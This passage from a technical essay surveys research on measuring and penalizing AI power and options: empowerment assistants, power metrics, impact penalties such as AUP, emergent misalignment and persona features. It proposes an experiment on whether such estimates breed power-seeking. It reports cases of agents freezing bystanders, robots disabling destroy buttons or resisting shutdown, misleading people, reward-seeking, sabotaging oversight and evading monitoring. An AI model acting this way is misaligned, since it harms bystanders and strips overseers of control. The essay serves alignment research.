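Training an assistant to empower a person avoids this problem, but it may still leave other people worse off. Yang and colleagues tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained one version of the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither version's reward included the bystander. After training, they compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

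The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment, in 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The paper defines any decrease as disempowerment, so if the tally followed this definition literally, an assistant with no consistent effect would count as harmful in about half of the layouts. In the last row, which is much clearer, the assistant that inferred goals kept freezing the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that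 the bystander would move randomly.

The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander without interfering. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. In another, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and it is not obvious how much weight each person should get.

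Heitzig and Potham try to derive the weights from explicit principles. For each goal $g$, they estimate $C_g$, a person's discounted chance of attaining it, given how that person is likely to behave and what the robot will do. They describe this as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. A person's power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ (zeta) is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, two certain options give 1 bit of power and four options with a 50% chance of success give 0. Because the estimate allows for human error, more options are not always better. For a person who makes a moderate number of mistakes, the best menu might have about 19 options, since a longer one would cause too many wrong choices. And if people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying.

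To combine the power of several people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ (xi) controls how strongly the measure favors people with little power. Suppose $\xi = 1$ and two people have 1 bit each. Taking away one person's only choice then lowers the total, however much power the other person gains. But the protection weakens as the group grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the total rises if one of them drops to 0 and the other two get more than 2 bits each, or four certain options. A larger $\xi$ would protect the first person in this case, but for any fixed value, enough other people's gains can outweigh one person's last choice.

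The only experiment so far doesn't test this formula, because it involved one person. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), trained a robot on a small grid where a locked door blocked the person's way. The robot first learned how the person would probably act for each possible goal, then learned its own policy while estimating the person's chances. In all five runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without learning which square the person wanted to reach.

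### Penalizing power within a team

In an earlier paper, *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) addressed concentrated power among artificial agents. They wanted teams that would keep working if one member failed or turned hostile. They define a teammate's power over an agent as the most the teammate could reduce that agent's reward by changing a single action. Each agent then maximizes the task reward minus a multiple of the power that others have over it.

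A test of the penalty used a version of Overcooked where two cooks can share a nearby pot or use private pots farther away. Sharing is faster, but it lets either cook ruin the other's soup with one wrong ingredient. Without the penalty, the team earned 104.9 points, and the power over the two cooks averaged 217 and 204. With the penalty, the better of two training methods reduced these figures to 86 and 77, and the team earned 94.4 points. The cooks' power over each other therefore fell by about 60%, while the team's reward fell by about 10%. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. The same method again kept power low, at about 135 points, with a similar loss of reward.

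To calculate the penalty efficiently, the program trains a separate adversary for each teammate. Each adversary learns the action that would do the agent the most damage. The team uses these adversaries only to plan around possible failures, but each one is also a policy that could be used as is for sabotage.

### A different target for the same estimate

Estimates of human power can also be used either to increase that power or to reduce it. Myers and colleagues note that a trivial change of sign would make their assistant minimize a person's empowerment, and that someone could use this to handicap political opponents.

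This isn't a good reason to avoid building such estimates. The assistants that harmed bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments were not rewarded for doing so, and their training included no estimate of the bystanders' empowerment. So leaving people's options out of an agent's objective does not protect those people. An estimate mainly makes deliberate harm easier, by showing which actions would reduce people's options.

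Even with the intended sign, an agent can have reasons to override people. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of vacation, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children. An assistant that maximized the parents' options might do so, for the same reason that the other agent takes the sushi to keep its own options open.

The agent can also gain a reason to preserve itself. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. The robot would usually leave the pause button working, unless it expected people to press it too often or considered its own help too valuable to interrupt. But it would usually disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. This reason grows stronger the more useful the robot is. Heitzig and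 Potham also expect that such a robot might gain more power than it gives people, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that helped them reach their goals.

They suggest maximizing the measure only partially, in case it leaves out something important. To discourage dependence, a designer could also make the robot plan as if it had a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or tries to minimize human power.

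Another possibility is to return to a penalty, but for reducing people's options instead of the agent's. With the inaction baseline, shutting the robot down usually incurs no penalty, because people do not have its help in the baseline either. The robot would therefore not resist shutdown to preserve people's options, though it would need a separate reason to be useful. This works only as long as people could manage without the robot. If a hospital has dismissed its nurses because the robot does their work, shutdown would leave the patients worse off than in the baseline, and the penalty would give the robot a reason to stay on.

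## Whether a learned estimate of options can become a drive for power

In each of these designs, a person decides whether an agent gains or loses reward when someone's options change. But a bug could reverse that choice, later training could override it, or the agent could come to pursue options as a goal of its own. How easily these things could happen depends on where the estimate is located in the system.

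### In a separate network, in shared layers or in a planner

In SafeLife, the estimate was outside the agent. Turner and colleagues used the frozen Q-network only to calculate the reward, so deleting it after training would not have changed the agent's behavior.

Someone would probably have to retrain such an agent with a different formula for it to start pursuing options. Reusing the old Q-network would save little work, since the encoder and the Q-network took only 22% of the training steps. The new agent would also not seek power in general, because the network estimates value for only one goal.

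The final agent could also have learned its own estimate. PPO trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic), which predicts how much reward is still to come. In the last stage that reward included the penalty, so to predict it well, the critic would have needed some of the features that signal a coming change in auxiliary value. Turner and colleagues don't report checking whether it learned them.

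An estimate can also share layers with the policy. The shared layers turn an observation into features, and separate output layers, called heads, turn these features into action choices and value predictions. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) describes agents with extra heads that predict value for other rewards from the same hidden layer as the main value function. Training the extra heads therefore changes the features the agent uses to act.

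But an agent doesn't have to pursue what its features measure. If one feature tracks how many options remain, the policy could use it to avoid losing options or to gain more, or could ignore it. To seek options, the agent would have to learn to favor actions that raise this feature. Ordinary training on a new task could teach it that if having more options brought more reward. The shared layers might give this agent a head start, because an agent without the feature would first have to learn what opens up options.

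*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that actors and critics need quite different features. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO and two similar algorithms on the 16 Procgen games, with the actor and critic either sharing layers or using separate ones. In PPO, a separate critic's features contained 41% more information about future reward than the shared features did, and 48% less about which action the agent had taken. A separate actor's features contained 23% more information about the action than the shared ones. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs enough information to decide whether to accept the part in front of it, while the critic needs the number of parts left to predict the agent's total reward.

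Information about options could therefore be stored in shared layers without affecting what the agent does. Sharing layers can also hurt performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that if the critic's training dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. In Garcin and colleagues' tests, separate networks did better than a shared one with four times as many parameters.

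Separate layers did not fully isolate the actor from the critic, though. PPO updates the actor according to how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Through these updates, the critic influenced which situations the agent got into, and the agent collected more experience that was informative for the critic. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared features, apparently because the agent's observations contained more of that information. So a value estimate can affect an agent's behavior during training even if the actor and critic share no layers.

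These experiments, like other research on auxiliary predictions, measured information and performance, not goals. Rafiee (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, found that predictions about a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, tended to help with the main task. AUP's auxiliary Q-values are predictions of this kind. *Work in Progress* (2020) counts one set of features as better than another if the agent performs better in the end or learns the same policy faster. An agent could score well by either standard and still start collecting options it doesn't need.

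A planner uses the estimate while the agent is running. It predicts the outcome of each action, combines the task reward with the penalty, and picks the action with the highest total. Such an agent could start seeking power without learning anything new. In the earlier choice between doing nothing, breaking something, grabbing a resource and swapping options, with no task reward, a planner with AUP's penalty does nothing. If someone edits the formula so that it adds the change in goal-averaged value, grabbing the resource scores 0.40 and the planner chooses it at the next step. Changing the formula back restores the old behavior just as quickly. An engineer can also inspect the formula to see whether the agent seeks options or only preserves them, whereas shared layers contain no single number that shows this.

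### What reward does to an agent

Turner argued in 2022 that agents don't generally come to pursue whatever their reward measures. If they did, a penalty on changed options would be more worrying. According to Turner, reward is better understood as strengthening the computations that led to it during training. Speaking of reward functions as goals can therefore mislead, especially for methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly. A 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues mentions this argument in a footnote but otherwise treats reward functions as goals.

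PPO makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turned out better than expected. Suppose a SafeLife agent happens to walk around a green pattern and gets more reward than expected. Training then strengthens whatever produced the detour, which could be just a habit of stepping around green cells. The agent could therefore avoid side effects without representing auxiliary value. If the designer later removed or reversed the penalty, the habit would remain until further training changed it.

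The argument is weaker for the small gridworlds, where a Q-learning agent chooses actions using estimates of future reward that include the penalty. But if the designer reversed the penalty and did no more training, even this agent's table of estimates would stay the same, and it would act as before.

Turner's argument also doesn't rule out that some agents will learn to pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern that favors actions the AI believes will lead to some result. A motivation gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes gets it selected in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that such selection could plausibly produce reward-seeking because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Language models may be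 especially likely to learn this goal because they learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins.

If the sign changed so that the formula rewarded options instead of penalizing them, a reward-seeking agent would have a reason to gather options as soon as it found out, even without retraining. An agent that had only learned careful habits would not have that immediate reason.

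The selection model also suggests that the choice of penalty matters. Because AUP penalizes gains, a motivation to gain options should lose influence when the agent acts on it. A loss-only penalty doesn't discourage that motivation and even favors some of the resulting behavior, since an agent that seeks options will also try not to lose them.

But AUP can discourage gains only if the training environment offers some. In the Options grid, an agent that seeks options and one that only preserves them get nearly the same reward, so training there gives little reason to expect one more than the other. If the agent then works in a building full of keys and unlocked computers, the difference between seeking and preserving options could be large. This seems a more likely way for an impact penalty to go wrong than a reversed sign, because it doesn't require a coding mistake.

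### The case for measuring options

The estimate could be a safeguard, a hazard, or something that makes little difference. The best argument for building it is that developers can't penalize an agent for gaining power, or even notice the gain, unless they can measure it. Song and colleagues' estimate, for example, was higher for entering a valid password. An agent without an estimator may still gain access to money, passwords and other machines.

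Research on language models has found related uses for measures of other traits. *Persona vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a program that generates prompts to encourage or discourage a given trait, such as flattering the user. The difference in the model's internal activity between responses to the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, called a persona vector. The more strongly the activity points in that direction, the more likely the model is to show the trait in its next response. Anthropic also used the vectors to find training examples that would strengthen a trait, including some that a language model judge had missed.

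Adding the same vector to a running model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. When Anthropic trained models on data that taught them bad traits and subtracted the vectors afterward, the traits weakened but the models became less capable. Adding the vectors during training worked better. Because the vectors already pushed the models toward the traits, training didn't have to change the models as much to fit the data. The models then acquired less of the traits and lost little or no general ability.

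Adding the same vector strengthened a trait in a running model but helped prevent it during training, so the effect depends on more than whether the vector is added or subtracted. Anthropic mainly tested evil, flattery and made-up facts on two small open models, so we don't know whether a vector for seeking options would behave the same way.

### The case against a ready-made target

An accurate measure of something harmful can also help produce it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers discovered this by accident while training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone. The model was rewarded according to a second network's predictions of human ratings and penalized for straying too far from the original model's text.

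While reorganizing the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model kept writing natural language, apparently because the two reversals canceled out for that part of the formula. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong.

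The rating network was separate from the model that wrote the text, so separating the two does not protect against a sign error during training. The researchers had wanted to combine them, partly to keep the rating network strong enough that the model couldn't exploit it. They gave up because they had at most 60,000 rated samples but 2 million training episodes, and the combined network overfitted to the ratings.

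A similar bug in AUP would not necessarily produce a power-seeking agent, because reversing the penalty would reward every change in auxiliary value, including losses. In the four-action example, the agent would earn 0.40 for grabbing the resource, but also 0.17 for breaking something.

The robot could also earn reward by pacing back and forth. If the charger is the only auxiliary goal, moving from three steps away to two changes the robot's Q-value by 0.073 compared with waiting, and so does moving back. Six steps of pacing would therefore earn more than grabbing the resource once. A reversed loss-only penalty would be more destructive, because it would reward the agent for ruining options but not for gaining them. To reward power itself, a designer would also have to remove the absolute value from AUP's formula, so that losses offset gains. Pacing would then earn nothing overall. The future-task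 method is closer to rewarding power, since removing its baseline was enough to make the agent take the sushi.

Later training could also redirect an agent without anyone changing the formula. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead to other kinds. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, with each set covering a single field such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

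To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that they used to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They took the 1,000 features that had become most active after the bad training, tested the effect of strengthening each one, and identified the ten with the most control over the behavior. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, while suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better.

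Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on another model. Because a reward is only one number, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training activated a representation the model already had. If so, training unrelated to options might also give a new role to a feature that tracks options.

However, only five of the 44 test questions were about power, and the researchers didn't count an answer as misaligned merely for expressing a desire for more power. So the results are weak evidence about power-seeking in particular. After training on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the bad behavior completely. The feature was also useful as a warning, because it sometimes revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the test answers did.

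A designer could also create the problem deliberately, by rewarding options as if they were valuable in themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose an agent earns 0.01 for every step it still has a choice of routes, and 1 for finishing its task, which ends the choice. With $\gamma = 0.995$, keeping the choice forever is worth $0.01/0.005 = 2$, more than the reward for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

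### Whether capable agents need the estimate at all

Both arguments assume that the estimate gives an agent or its developers something they would otherwise lack. But any agent that plans well has to know what its actions make possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents that can pursue many different goals.

Their theorem covers goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in sequence. The agent may fail sometimes, but its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, either of which would count as success. What it does first indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the goals, they can work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at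 most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an action that works half the time, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 when $n = 101$ and at most 0.024 when $n = 1{,}001$.

Anyone who has these probabilities can calculate reachability, auxiliary Q-values and POWER. So for a sufficiently general agent, refusing to build an estimator would only mean that someone had to extract this information first.

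However, the theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which rules out the irreversible changes that matter most for side effects, such as broken vases and permanent shutdown. It also guarantees little about rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of some result, the error with $n = 101$ can be almost five times as large as the probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that we can't recover anything useful about these probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals for the next step. The theorem also doesn't apply to a SafeLife agent trained for a single task.

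A policy may contain the information needed to compare how many options different actions leave open, but not use it to do so. An explicit estimate puts that comparison into one number, which a penalty or bonus can use directly. The estimate probably matters most for agents too limited to have learned the same thing from their tasks.

### Instrumental behavior without an estimator

Language models can already produce plans for keeping control without being given auxiliary Q-values. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios involving behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves and evading monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short instruction telling the model either to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept being overridden.

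Changing a few sentences of instruction sharply changed how often the same model proposed or endorsed such behavior. The 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions did so in 81.69% of its responses under the first instruction and 2.82% under the second. The version without instruction training was less affected, with rates of 60% and 25.35%.

This supports the view that a separate estimate adds little, at least for language models. But Hoscilowicz cautions against treating such responses as signs of an inner drive. The models wrote about imaginary situations, and no test omitted both instructions, so we can't tell how they would respond by default. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) also argue in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviors a model hides or resists.

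Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly misaligned. The models' training did not include an impact penalty, so the result doesn't show whether learning to conserve options makes an agent more likely to seek them.

### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would be to train an agent with an impact penalty, remove the penalty, and see how readily the agent learns to gain power on a new task. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Krakovna and colleagues report doing this.

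Turner and colleagues changed the task partway through in two experiments. In SafeLife, agents trained for two million steps on easier levels without spawners before moving to the harder append-spawn levels. The AUP agent kept its penalty after the move, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have learned without one. In the delayed-specification experiments, the score after the goal changed measured what was still possible from the agent's position, not what a trained network would do.

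A better experiment could use grids that are small enough to calculate POWER exactly but contain keys, locked rooms and fragile objects. In the first stage, agents with equally large policy networks would learn the same task under different conditions:

| Agent | Predictions in the policy's shared layers | Reward in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Task only |
| Separate estimate | None | Task minus AUP penalty |
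| Shared estimate | Auxiliary Q-values | Task minus AUP penalty |
| Prediction only | Auxiliary Q-values | Task only |
| Unrelated prediction | Something irrelevant to options, such as floor color | Task minus AUP penalty |
| Power-seeking | Auxiliary Q-values | Task plus the change in goal-averaged value |

To keep the penalties equal, the program would calculate all of them from the same exact values. Half of the agents in each group would train in levels with keys to collect, and the other half in levels where they could only lose options. This would test whether AUP discourages power-seeking only when the agent has had a chance to gain something.

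In the second stage, the experimenters would remove the penalty, the bonus and the prediction heads, and train every agent on three new tasks. In the first, the reward is behind a locked door, and the agent needs a key that also opens other rooms. In the second, the agent has to make an equally long detour that opens nothing. In the third, a key lies near the agent's path, but it doesn't help with the task and picking it up takes an extra step. The experimenters would count the episodes each agent needs to learn the first two tasks, and how often it picks up the useless key. They would need many runs per group, because the SafeLife results varied so much between sets of levels.

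If the estimate is mainly a safeguard, the penalized agents should pick up fewer useless keys than the ordinary agent, at least for a while after the penalty is removed. If it is a hazard, agents with auxiliary Q-values in their shared layers should learn to unlock the door faster than the ordinary agent, but not the detour. Results from the prediction-only agent would show whether the features are enough to cause this, and results from the agent with unrelated predictions would show whether any extra prediction has the same effect.

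Faster learning would show only that an agent had become better at gaining power when a task called for it. Picking up useless keys would be stronger evidence that it had learned to seek options for their own sake. The power-seeking agent should pick them up at first, and if it doesn't, the test is probably not sensitive enough. Both predictions could also be right, since the penalized agents might leave useless keys alone but learn more quickly to take useful ones.

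If the estimate adds little, the first five agents should behave alike. They are less likely to do so in a small grid, where an agent trained on one task may learn almost nothing about its other options. The experimenters could repeat the first stage with 10 and then 100 different tasks. If capable agents learn which states keep options open anyway, the ordinary agent should catch up with the others as the number of tasks grows.
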